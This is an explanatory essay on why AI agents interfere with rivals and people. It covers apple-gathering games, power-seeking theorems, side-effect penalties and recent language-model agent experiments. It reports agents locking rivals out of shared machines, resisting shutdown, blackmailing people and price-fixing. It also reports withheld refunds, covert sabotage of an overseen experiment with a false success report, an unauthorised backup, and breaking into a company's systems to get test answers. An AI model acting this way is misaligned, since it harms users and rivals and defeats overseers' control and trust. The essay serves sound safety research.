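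Learning went through three phases. For about 900 episodes the players wandered about collecting apples and stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. They then became so good at collecting that, at the worst point, they exhausted the apples about halfway through each episode and gathered less than half of what they had gathered when moving at random. From about episode 1,500 they learned that removing another player when apples were very scarce saved apples for themselves, and they gradually began to attack when apples were less scarce too. As attacks increased, the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, because some players were always out of the game and the apples had time to grow back. When the experimenters disabled the beam, the players learned to use the apples much less sustainably.

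The recovered harvest counts every player, including those whom others had removed, so interference raised the group's total here. The players weren't rewarded for conserving apples; each attacked for its own benefit, and the stock survived as a by-product. The group would have done better with less fighting. Perolat and colleagues simulated groups with different numbers of attackers and found that, late in training, attackers always earned more than non-attackers. The only stable outcome was for everyone to attack, but the average player earned most when seven players didn't attack. A limit on how many apples each player could take might have protected the stock without removing anyone, but the players had no way to agree on one.

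In another experiment, only one of twelve players had a beam. The armed player took over a small part of the map, kept the others out and harvested its territory sustainably, while most of the rest of the map ran out of apples. It also collected more than a typical unarmed player. By clearing a whole area, it avoided the problem with a crowded patch, where an attacker does the work of removing a rival and everyone else shares the benefit.

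Walls made such territories easier to hold. When all players had beams and the map contained enclosed regions, earnings became more unequal as the regions became easier to guard. The first player to learn how to exclude others could keep most of the apples for a long time. On one map, where some regions were richer than others, the other players never caught up. This fits Brown's idea closely, since a region with one entrance is easier to defend than one with several. The layout of a workplace can therefore affect whether robots learn to block each other, even if their rewards stay the same.

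Both games are now old and used networks that were tiny by current standards, but researchers still use their basic design. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), language models play an apple game in which freezing a competitor again earns nothing directly. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues dropped the reward altogether in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025). They let populations of simulated creatures, the largest with more than 60,000, evolve on a grid. Each creature that gathered enough food and water produced a slightly altered copy of itself. An attack killed every creature in the nine squares in front of the attacker.

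The creatures evolved to attack, although attacks earned no score. Creatures that could see attacked relatively rarely, but about 75 percent of their attacks killed. Blind creatures sometimes killed at high rates too, apparently partly because they gathered in dense clusters where an attack could hardly miss. The sighted creatures' accuracy is consistent with the finding that attacking well takes ability. But an attacker can eat the food that a killed creature drops, so these creatures may have attacked for food. The experiment therefore does not isolate the benefit of removing a competitor.

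### Attacks without a clear incentive

An agent may also attack when it has little or nothing to gain. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) trained pairs of agents in a walled room. The agents could strike at close range and collect items that restored health, and they lost health whenever they left a shrinking safe zone. In the simplest version, an agent earned 1 for every step it stayed alive, and the episode continued until both were dead. An agent had no obvious reason to hurt the other while the zone was large enough for two. After 10 million steps of training, the agents did not seek each other out, but each almost always struck when the other came within reach.

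In a second version, the episode ended as soon as only one agent was left. Fanti classed this version as more competitive, but the agents became peaceful. An agent that killed its opponent ended the episode and lost any further reward it could have earned by staying alive. The agents kept attacking when no opponent was in range but almost stopped when one was, and killings nearly ceased.

The reward formula has no penalty for striking, so in the first version training put little pressure on agents to drop the habit, whether or not it benefited them. By the classification in the previous section, these attacks look accidental. They differ from the case of the stalled taxis, which could not deal with the situation, because the agents in the second version could recognise an opponent and hold back.

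In the first version, the agents may have killed for a small gain that Fanti did not measure, since a dead opponent cannot take health items or strike back. Retraining the agents with their own supplies of items and immunity to attack would remove both possible benefits. If they still struck at each other, the attacks would be accidents.

Fanti's rule change threatened agents with the loss of all later reward, so it does not show how small a loss would have been enough, but it does show that an agent can stop attacking without any reward for kindness. In a further version, the reward rose by 100 for a killing and fell by 100 for a death, and killings still stayed close to zero. Fanti suggests that the bonus was too small compared with the reward for surviving longer. The agents in that version also moved erratically and often strayed outside the safe zone, so they may just have learned the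 game badly.

The attacks returned when the agents played in two teams of two. Killing one opponent did not end the episode, and the agents attacked almost any opponent in range. Late in training they scattered across the room and sometimes ignored the safe zone, perhaps because they had learned that being near others was dangerous. If so, attacks that did little for the attackers were driving other agents away from the safe zone.

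### Rivals that can only share

In *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) study two learners that cannot attack each other. Both start at one end of a row of sites, where they know of a small reward. A larger reward, unknown to both, lies at the other end. Each learner explores at a fixed rate. One that explores more is more likely to find the larger reward but also wanders away from it more often. If both are at the same site, they split its reward. Neither can push the other out or block its way, so they compete purely by exploitation, meaning that a learner loses only because the other takes half.

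Competition still changes what each learner should do. If one learner never leaves the start, the other gets only half the small reward by staying there, so the distant reward becomes as attractive as one twice its size would be to a lone learner. In a stable outcome, both explore, both stay, or one explores while the other stays, depending on the distance and the size of the rewards. In the last case, two identical learners divide the territory without threatening or fighting each other.

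The learners can also end up worse off than necessary. When the distant reward was 2.1 times the near one and four steps away, an outcome in which both learners explored gave them only 84 percent of the total reward from the best stable outcome. Learners that adjusted their exploration gradually still ended up there from 83 percent of starting points. Many of these bad outcomes disappear when a learner that has found the distant reward can send the other a simple signal.

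The learners have a strong motive to interfere. Suppose both are at the distant site, equally splitting a reward of R per step, and one acquires a beam that takes two steps to use and removes the other for 25 steps. It would lose R while using the beam and gain an extra 12.5R while the other was gone. The learners compete peacefully only because the model contains no such action. So even if we see two systems share a resource peacefully, we know little about what either would learn to do if it could lock the other out.

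### Power as a means to many goals

In these games, the designers decided what the agents would compete for. According to a more general argument, usually called instrumental convergence, control over resources helps with almost any goal, so agents may come into conflict whatever their designers ask of them. The computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized this idea mathematically in a 2021 paper, and Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extended the results from perfect decision-makers to a wide range of imperfect ones.

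Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s onwards under a given reward function, which assigns a reward to each state. R(s), the reward in s itself, is subtracted because power should concern the future. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

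"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that states with more options have at least as much power under most reward functions, in a particular sense of "most". For example, an agent might be able to switch off, which leads permanently to state A, or stay on and make a permanent choice between states B and C. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. In four of them, B or C has the highest reward, so a far-sighted agent stays on. It does so because two of the three states that could have the highest reward are reachable only by staying on, not because it places any special value on being on.

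This example has no rival, and the theorems hold without one. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted agents would gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", as Thorstad (2024) notes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. A further argument is needed to show that an agent that keeps its options open will harm others.

Harris and Simon Suo looked for that connection in simulations of two agents on small grids. One agent, representing a human, first learned to pursue its goal alone. The other, representing an AI, then learned its best response while the human agent's behaviour stayed fixed. They repeated this for many randomly chosen pairs of goals and calculated each agent's power for every combination of positions. On a three-by-three grid, when the goals were identical, the human agent had the most power if the AI was in the centre,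 where the AI had the most moves available. When the goals were unrelated, the human agent had less power if the AI was there. In a later experiment on a more complicated grid, this conflict was stronger when the agents could not occupy the same cell.

Unrelated goals can therefore set agents against each other even when neither agent's goal is to make the other fail. But the random goals rewarded the joint position of both agents, so each agent's reward depended on where the other stood. The AI also had an advantage because it adapted to a human agent that could not adapt to it. The power figures show which arrangements suited each agent, not how often one attacked or blocked the other. The experiment with exclusive cells comes closest to interference, because an agent keeps the other out of a cell by standing in it.

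Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, trained assistants to help one person by maximising that person's "empowerment", a measure of how much control they have over their surroundings. In simulated settings with more than one person, this could significantly reduce another person's influence. This happened because the objective took no account of the second person, not because the assistants were seeking power for themselves.

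### Thorstad's objection and the replies

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals, but separates this from the stronger claims that many intelligent agents will pursue power and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Although money is also useful for many goals, Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law also matter. An agent with several goals may likewise refuse an effective means to one goal because it conflicts with the others.

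Thorstad also questions what we can learn by counting reward functions, because designers do not choose rewards at random and the count depends on how we describe the options. Suppose a designer replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. The same theorem now implies that most reward functions favour going there permanently. If a sensible agent would see that all these states amount to being off, we need to know what the agent values, and we cannot learn that by counting states. This seems to me a strong objection to using the theorems to predict what a particular system will do, though it does not affect the mathematics.

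Thorstad's case about behaviour is weaker. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, and the model refused for sound moral reasons. Turner had already answered this type of argument in the dissertation by pointing out that a system may know what people want and still pursue something else. A model's answer in conversation is also poor evidence of what it would do when acting on a task. Thorstad's broader challenge still stands, since Turner's reply shows only that such a system is possible, not that training is likely to produce one.

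Other philosophers take a middle position. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but thinks it may have limited use for prediction, partly because an agent's options cannot always be clearly ranked by power. Gallow argues that an agent with randomly chosen desires has two opposing tendencies. It leans towards actions that open up more choices, because more plans begin with them, but away from those same plans because they leave more to chance. Gallow does not know which tendency would be stronger in a given case.

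Thorstad also reports Gallow's point that getting rid of other agents can close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. For example, a robot that disables the only technician in a building no longer has to compete with them for the lift, but it also loses its only source of repairs. It may have more power if the technician keeps working.

### From power in general to one rival

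The general argument does little to settle whether an agent will interfere with a particular rival. A robot can widen its options by charging its battery, which need not affect anyone, by using up a shared supply of parts, which is exploitation, or by locking another robot out, which is interference. The theorems don't determine which of these the robot will choose. An agent can also interfere without any general drive for power, as the players in Gathering did when they attacked to get a few more apples.

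Thorstad's objection is also limited here. It mainly targets the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity, which requires far more than an incentive to shut a door. If a warehouse robot is rewarded only for parcels, and training has given it no other aim, it has no reason to forgo the extra parcels it gets by delaying its rival. Thorstad's point about competing goals matters when the agent also cares about something else, because harming the rival may then set back the agent's other goals.

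Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares quantified this trade-off in a 2015 model, which Thorstad describes in detail. Their agent divides its resources among separate regions of the world and adds up how much it values the state of each. An agent indifferent to a region will strip it of resources whenever doing so lets the agent achieve more elsewhere and it has no better way to get them. If the region's state can change the agent's total by at most c, a gain of more than c elsewhere is enough to make the agent take something. This is the apple inequality with an extra term for concern about the victim.

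Thorstad replies that designers choose how much weight the human region gets and could easily make it large. That may be feasible for one robot and one known rival. The designer of the warehouse robot could estimate how many parcels it gains by shutting a door, and penalize delaying the other robot by more than that. This is harder when the designer does not know which rivals the agent will meet or which ways of delaying them it will find.

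## What language-model agents do to rivals and to people

Designers of language-model agents can rarely list the rivals their agents will meet. A language model is a program that learns to continue text, first from a huge collection of human writing and then from rewards for helpful answers and finished tasks. When engineers connect it to tools, it can run commands, edit files and send messages for hours at a time, often alongside other agents. The players in Gathering learned to attack in the same game in which the experimenters observed them. Most of the language models below, by contrast, had no training in the situations where researchers tested them, so we cannot assume that they were rewarded for attacking.

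### Three agents and one program

The most direct test of what such agents do to each other comes from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The researchers started three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine, which all three could reach, ran a Python program. The researchers told each copy to move this program to a different programming language, and none of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Each model went through 120 four-hour episodes.

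The three orders conflicted, so the agents got in each other's way. With every model, they quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging the others while protecting their own work. The victims lost running programs, their accounts on the shared machine, or the permissions they needed to install anything. Displacing a rival (replacing its version of the program) and disabling it (taking away its access) both help with the task. A locked-out rival may be unable to undo anything for the rest of the episode, so the time gained is by itself worth far more than the effort of locking it out.

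Anthropic classed an episode as ending by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. It classed the rest as unresolved. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or stayed unresolved. The software vendor hyrax.dev reads Anthropic's chart as showing that 61 percent ended by force for Sonnet 4.6 and 60 percent for Opus 4.6. LobsterBlog gives the same figures and says the other episodes stayed unresolved, though Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out that a few ended by truce or passivity.

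The share of truces is a poor measure of how peacefully a model behaved before the end. Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview often locked the other agents out before restoring their access and making peace, and these episodes still count as truces. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner. One Mythos Preview agent recognized the harm when considering whether to take away the others' access. It called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues" but weighed it against an endless struggle that would leave the service unusable.

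In many truces, the agents wrote apologies, removed what they had installed against each other and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a contest instead, and the language whose version performed best won. An agent working in Rust proposed criteria under which Rust would probably win, and its private reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted defeat and gave up the tasks their users had assigned.

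A commentary on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), objects that this kind of truce leaves two of three users without what they asked for. Two users had to lose in any case, since the program could not end up in three languages, but asking a human would have let people choose which two. The commentary also objects, more damagingly for any forecast, that the researchers supplied both the conflicting orders and the administrator rights that made lockouts possible. The percentages therefore measure how a conflict develops once it exists, not how often agents get into one.

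Some of the same models mostly avoided trouble when they had no conflicting orders. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game together for 12 hours, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this by working on separate files. The agents on the shared server could not, because all three had to change the same program.

### A jammed queue

Agents can also ruin one another's work without attacking anyone. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no way to communicate. The agents soon flooded the system with small programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs.

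The agents interfered by depriving one another, since their requests used up capacity and no agent touched another's jobs. Anthropic treats the episode as a failure of conformity. Copies of one model in the same position tend to make the same decision. Asking more often helps an agent only while the others ask less often, and once all of them do it, everyone waits.

The reason for the congestion is harder to classify. One agent's gain is hard to separate from the others' loss, as with taxis competing for a fixed number of passengers. But no agent gained from the congestion, because it delayed every agent's jobs. A rule against touching other agents' accounts would have stopped the lockouts on the shared server, but it would not have reduced the congestion in this queue. It is unclear how much the agents lost, because the figures come from a single run, with no comparison run in which the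 agents waited their turn.

### A conflict that nobody planned

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a conflict among agents whose tasks were compatible. The agents were solving mathematics problems, and a fault in the surrounding software sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many of the agents shut down others in their folder and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some mistakenly blamed an automatic safety filter for stopping their work.

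One agent's correct answer took nothing from another, so the agents competed only for the resources they needed to work. Shutting down a neighbour may have freed files and requests for the agent that did it, in which case the interference would have helped with the task. To confirm this, we would need to know whether the attackers solved more problems than agents that left their neighbours alone.

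Anthropic found this one instance while monitoring most of its internal use of the model, and it describes such conflicts as very rare. They may be rare partly because agents seldom shared a workspace by mistake. Still, the case makes it less likely that agents fight only when a researcher has given them contradictory orders.

### Attacks under scarcity

In the simulated orchards, scarcity made attacks worthwhile. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) looked for a similar effect in language models by adapting Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple creatures compete for food on a grid. An agent spends 1 unit of energy to stay where it is and 2 to move, and dies when its energy runs out. It can share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take what the victim had. The instructions listed these options but set no goal.

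In the harshest test, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They then repeated the test with one added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure and warned it that the poison in its path would soon kill it. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model did what the column describes.

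| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |

The one added sentence seems to have made GPT-4o attack much less often. However, every rate for attacking and sharing is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and in one of six with it. A difference at least that large would occur about 8 percent of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

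Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a hint that GPT-4o's aggression reflected a real survival instinct, and they propose that language models absorb such instincts from human writing. The results in the last column fit this explanation poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials, apparently to live longer, but obeyed the order to cross the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross, but it never attacked and gave energy away in most trials. If a single survival drive explained both results, the models that killed to survive should also have avoided the poison.

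The attack didn't help the attacker much either, because with no food on the map, the victim's energy would keep it alive for at most 20 more steps. The models didn't have to invent the idea, since the instructions stated that they could kill others for energy. Milder wording produced similar behaviour in preliminary tests, but it still included attacking as an option.

The study also does not isolate the effect of scarcity, as the experiments with Gathering did, because its runs with plentiful food differed in length and in the number of agents. In those longer runs, with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked only occasionally, as we would expect if scarcity encourages attacks. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates should not be used to predict how current models behave.

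### Competing for customers

Agents have a more ordinary reason to harm one another when they run competing businesses, as they do in Vending-Bench Arena, a vending machine simulation from Andon Labs. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes an agent that agreed with its competitors to fix prices, raised its own prices for core drinks by about 34 percent, and frequently threatened a price war against anyone who broke the agreement. Carrying out the threat would be punishment, since a price war would also reduce the agent's own profit.

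The simulated customers also lose money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs, and that in one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, refunded $655 and still won, so an agent could do well in this market without keeping money it owed customers.

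It is hard to infer from this how either model would treat real customers. Anthropic reports that in similar tests Fable 5 excused some of its conduct on the grounds that customers were "part of the simulation anyway", though it refused to commit insurance fraud even in a simulation and under pressure. Fable 5 treated the artificial setting as a reason to behave worse, whereas GPT-4o attacked less when Masumori and Ikegami told it that it was in a game. There may be no general rule for adjusting simulation results to predict how a model would behave in reality.

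### People in the way

People become an agent's rivals when they control a decision or permission it needs. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional workplaces. The models sometimes harmed people who threatened their goals or continued operation, for instance by blackmailing them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for further failures of this kind in newer models.

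In one of their scenarios, the model works as a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment on another AI system, and the project's leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one of the secret cases, it made the experiment ineffective and reported success, and the team found out only by asking direct questions. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once, by saving an unauthorised backup. Open interference was much more common. Opus 4.6 stopped or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7, but they told the team, and a team that knows its experiment is on hold can restart it.

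The model's task was to run the experiment, but it acted on an objection that its prompt and the simulated office messages attributed to it. This behaviour was therefore neither an accident nor a means to the assigned task. The warehouse robot, by contrast, shuts the door to do exactly what its engineer rewards.

Interfering with a user can also protect other people. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 found evidence that a company's founder was misleading investors about how much money they would receive. In one run, it helped hide a suspicious payment. In another, it alerted the lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. A measure that recorded only whether the agent obstructed its user would rank the second run as worse.

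Lynch and colleagues caution against treating their figures as typical rates. They searched for situations that would produce failures and refined the scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

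Some agents have acted against real people whose right to refuse code stood in the agents' way. After a volunteer who maintains the plotting library matplotlib rejected an agent's proposed change, the agent published a personal attack to pressure him into reversing the decision. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that, during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 pressured another volunteer maintainer to accept harmful code.

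Anderson also describes how a group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a security test they were taking. Some of them cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse such work, so we can't infer from the incident what its ordinary products would do.

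In an account of its own security incidents, Anthropic identifies two recurring faults, which are recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which Claude ignored or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent with the second fault may attack deliberately without realizing that the victim is real. Teaching it to care more about real people would not help much if it still mistook them for part of an exercise.

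### Learned, imitated or induced

A penalty in the training reward acts directly only on behaviour that occurs during training. It matters, then, whether these agents learned to interfere by earning rewards, picked up the behaviour from human text, or responded to something peculiar in the test. Each explanation makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
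| Learned from task training | Interference grows as reward training proceeds, and shrinks if the developer leaves out the tasks that rewarded it |
| Imitated from text | Interference appears before any reward training, and changes with names and stories even when nobody's gains change |
| Induced by the set-up | Interference depends on the instructions, tools or shared resources, in models with different training |

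The most thorough evidence concerns blackmail and similar acts against people. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for why the Claude 4 models did this. The safety training might have rewarded such acts by mistake, other training might have produced them indirectly, or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned from text. The researchers favour the third explanation. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversation, whereas the tests gave the models tools and let them act.

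In one scenario, harmful behaviour was significantly more common when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the model was partly continuing a story about some other machine. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the harm, even though the researchers had not written the stories to resemble the tests. Training on a larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Later reward training did not undo these improvements, and behaviour continued to improve during it.

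The stories alone don't establish what caused the habit, since they might equally have weakened one that came from somewhere else. The reward-training result is stronger evidence, because a habit created by rewards should have grown as the rewards continued. But that result applies only to the mixture of tasks in those runs and to fictional dilemmas involving people. The experiments didn't test whether rewards teach agents to lock each other out.

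Kutasov and colleagues also found that training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests lowered the average rate of harmful behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered it to about 3 percent. A set of examples one-tenth the size, in which the assistant advised a person facing a dilemma, worked just as well.

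Success on one test did not carry over to every situation. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero for harmful behaviour on the original evaluation. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both released after Haiku 4.5, still fought over the shared server.

In the business simulations, there is more reason to suspect that the behaviour was learned. Anderson writes that Claude began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals after Anthropic introduced training to help it resist hostile agents. Anthropic also blamed the model's business-task training. Anderson reports that Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* still shows the model fixing prices and threatening price wars, so Anderson overstates the change in saying that the behaviour disappeared. If leaving out the training reduced the behaviour without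 ending it, the training was part of the cause. The instruction to make a profit could explain some of what remained. In a separate pricing game, Anthropic gave sellers a private channel and the goal of maximising their own profits, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

Anderson expects different kinds of training to teach different harmful behaviors. If developers reward each agent for its share of a joint result, agents may claim credit they haven't earned or hide their work from the others. Competitive tasks may reward exploiting rivals. Even purely cooperative training may teach an agent to follow the group when it shouldn't. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face.

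The shared-server experiment does not settle the question. The conflicting orders clearly contributed, but the set-up was the same for every model, so it cannot explain why Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce while Opus 4.6 mostly did not. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. That describes how the models differed but does not trace the difference to text or to rewards, both of which may have changed between models.

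Another Anthropic test compared different models in the same situations. The researchers took real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. They cut each session just before the destructive act and had different models continue from there in a simulation. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8 and that its actions did wider damage, so the situation alone could not have been responsible. Such actions were still rare, even though every session was chosen because a model had acted destructively in it.

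The choice of test also affects what researchers see. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that security evaluations favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. Behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand attempts will probably turn up in that many runs, whatever its cause.

To separate learning from imitation, a developer could save copies of one model at successive stages of training and run each through the shared-server experiment. If lockouts were already common after training on text and a little conversation, and later training did not increase them, imitation would be the better explanation. A rise during reward training would point to learning. Early copies might lack the skill to lock anyone out, just as small networks in Gathering could not aim, so the developer would also have to count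 failed attempts and check separately that each copy could carry out a lockout when told to.

The developer could test the set-up by keeping the model fixed and giving each agent its own copy of the program, so that one agent's success would not harm another's work. Any attacks that continued would not be serving the task. The developer could then restore the conflict and change only the wording, for example by describing the other agents as colleagues. If the rate of attacks changed while the gains from attacking stayed the same, the agents would not be responding only to what they stood to gain or lose.

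The causes may also work together. A model could have picked up the idea of locking out a rival from text and learned persistence from rewarded practice, and neither would do much harm without administrator rights. Testing every saved copy of the model with and without conflicting orders would help reveal such a combination. If later copies attacked more only when the orders conflicted, reward training would have strengthened the response to rivalry without making the model more aggressive in general.

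## How side-effect penalties work, and how they can cause interference

A designer who doesn't know which rivals an agent will meet cannot write a rule for every way of harming them. Side-effect penalties, also called impact regularization, are meant to make such rules unnecessary. The designer penalizes the agent for any change to the world and relies on the task reward to make the necessary changes worthwhile.

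Side effects are still common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks. In 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also made changes the user had not authorised. It might send a message without knowing which email the user meant. To detect such changes, the testers had to list what the agent was allowed to alter in each task. A general side-effect penalty, if it worked, would make those lists unnecessary.

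### Reward minus penalty

Most proposals fit a formula that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out while working at DeepMind. After each action, the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the task reward and s is the present state, a full description of where everything and everyone is. The formula compares s with another state, the baseline s′. The deviation measure d gives the difference between them as a number, and the penalty weight β sets how much that number counts against the task reward.

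A flat ban on irreversible change would be simpler but too strict, because it would rule out even making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Suppose a kitchen robot gets a reward of 10 for an omelette, and the broken eggs count as a deviation of 0.2. A vase stands on the shortest path to the stove. Breaking it would add 0.1 to the deviation, and walking around it takes time, which reduces the robot's reward by 0.5. With any penalty weight between 5 and 47.5, the robot makes the omelette and spares the vase. But if the reward for the omelette were only 1.4, no weight would make the robot do both. Below about 4.7, it would break the vase and make the omelette, and above that it would not make the omelette at all.

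*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) says that designers usually choose the penalty's weight by starting high and lowering it until the agent does its task. The range of useful weights can be very small, so a single reduction may turn an agent that does nothing into one that does damage.

### Three baselines

Suppose a robot starts work at nine o'clock and it is now ten past. With a starting-state baseline, the formula compares the room with how it was at nine. With an inaction baseline, it compares the room with how it would be now if the robot had done nothing since nine. With a stepwise inaction baseline, it compares the room with how it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action.

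The starting-state and inaction baselines are identical if the robot is the only thing that moves, but they differ once other agents are present. Any change a visitor made between 9:00 and 9:10 counts as a deviation from the starting state, but not from the inaction baseline, because it also happens in the imagined room where the robot does nothing.

In the blog post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (published as Vika, 2020), Krakovna explains that an inaction baseline represents what happens by default, not what ought to happen. Its purpose is to avoid penalizing the agent for things it did not cause.

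### Measuring lost options

The deviation measure must also weight some changes more heavily than others. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) shows why physical size is a poor guide. If an agent's actions very slightly unbalanced the Earth, the planets' orbits would shift over a billion years. Killing every human would count as a tiny change in comparison if change were measured by the mass displaced. Researchers have therefore mostly measured change by the options it removes.

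The basic quantity is reachability, written R(x; y), which expresses how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ].

N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the state, E is the average over random outcomes, and max means the agent takes the best possible route. With a discount factor γᵣ below 1, states that take longer to reach have a lower reachability, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γᵣ is 1, the number of steps makes no difference, and R is the probability that the agent ever reaches the state.

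The unreachability measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline:

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′).

It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything it cannot undo, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to correct this:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of such states. For each state, the formula compares how reachable it would be from the baseline with how reachable it is now. The max replaces any gain with zero, so only losses count. A related measure, attainable utility, instead compares how much reward the agent could collect under various goals.

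With two vases, there are four states, since each vase can be intact or broken. An agent that breaks one vase can still reach two of the four states, so with γᵣ equal to 1 the deviation is 1/2. If it breaks both, it can reach only one state, and the deviation is 3/4. Each broken vase increases the deviation, but by less than the one before. With ten vases, breaking the first adds 1/2 and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001. The same arithmetic applies when an agent permanently disables rivals one after another, if each rival can only be working or disabled.

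These numbers measure what the agent could still bring about, not what anyone else could. They also treat all states as equally important, although designers could give some more weight. Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a useful measure probably cannot be independent of what people value. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller loses reward for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a process that emits a little poison over one that emits more oxygen.

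### Taking somebody's sushi

Krakovna and colleagues built Sushi, a small simulated restaurant divided into squares, to test for interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square elsewhere in the room. It can get there without touching the food, or step onto the belt and push the dish off on the way. Both routes take the same number of steps.

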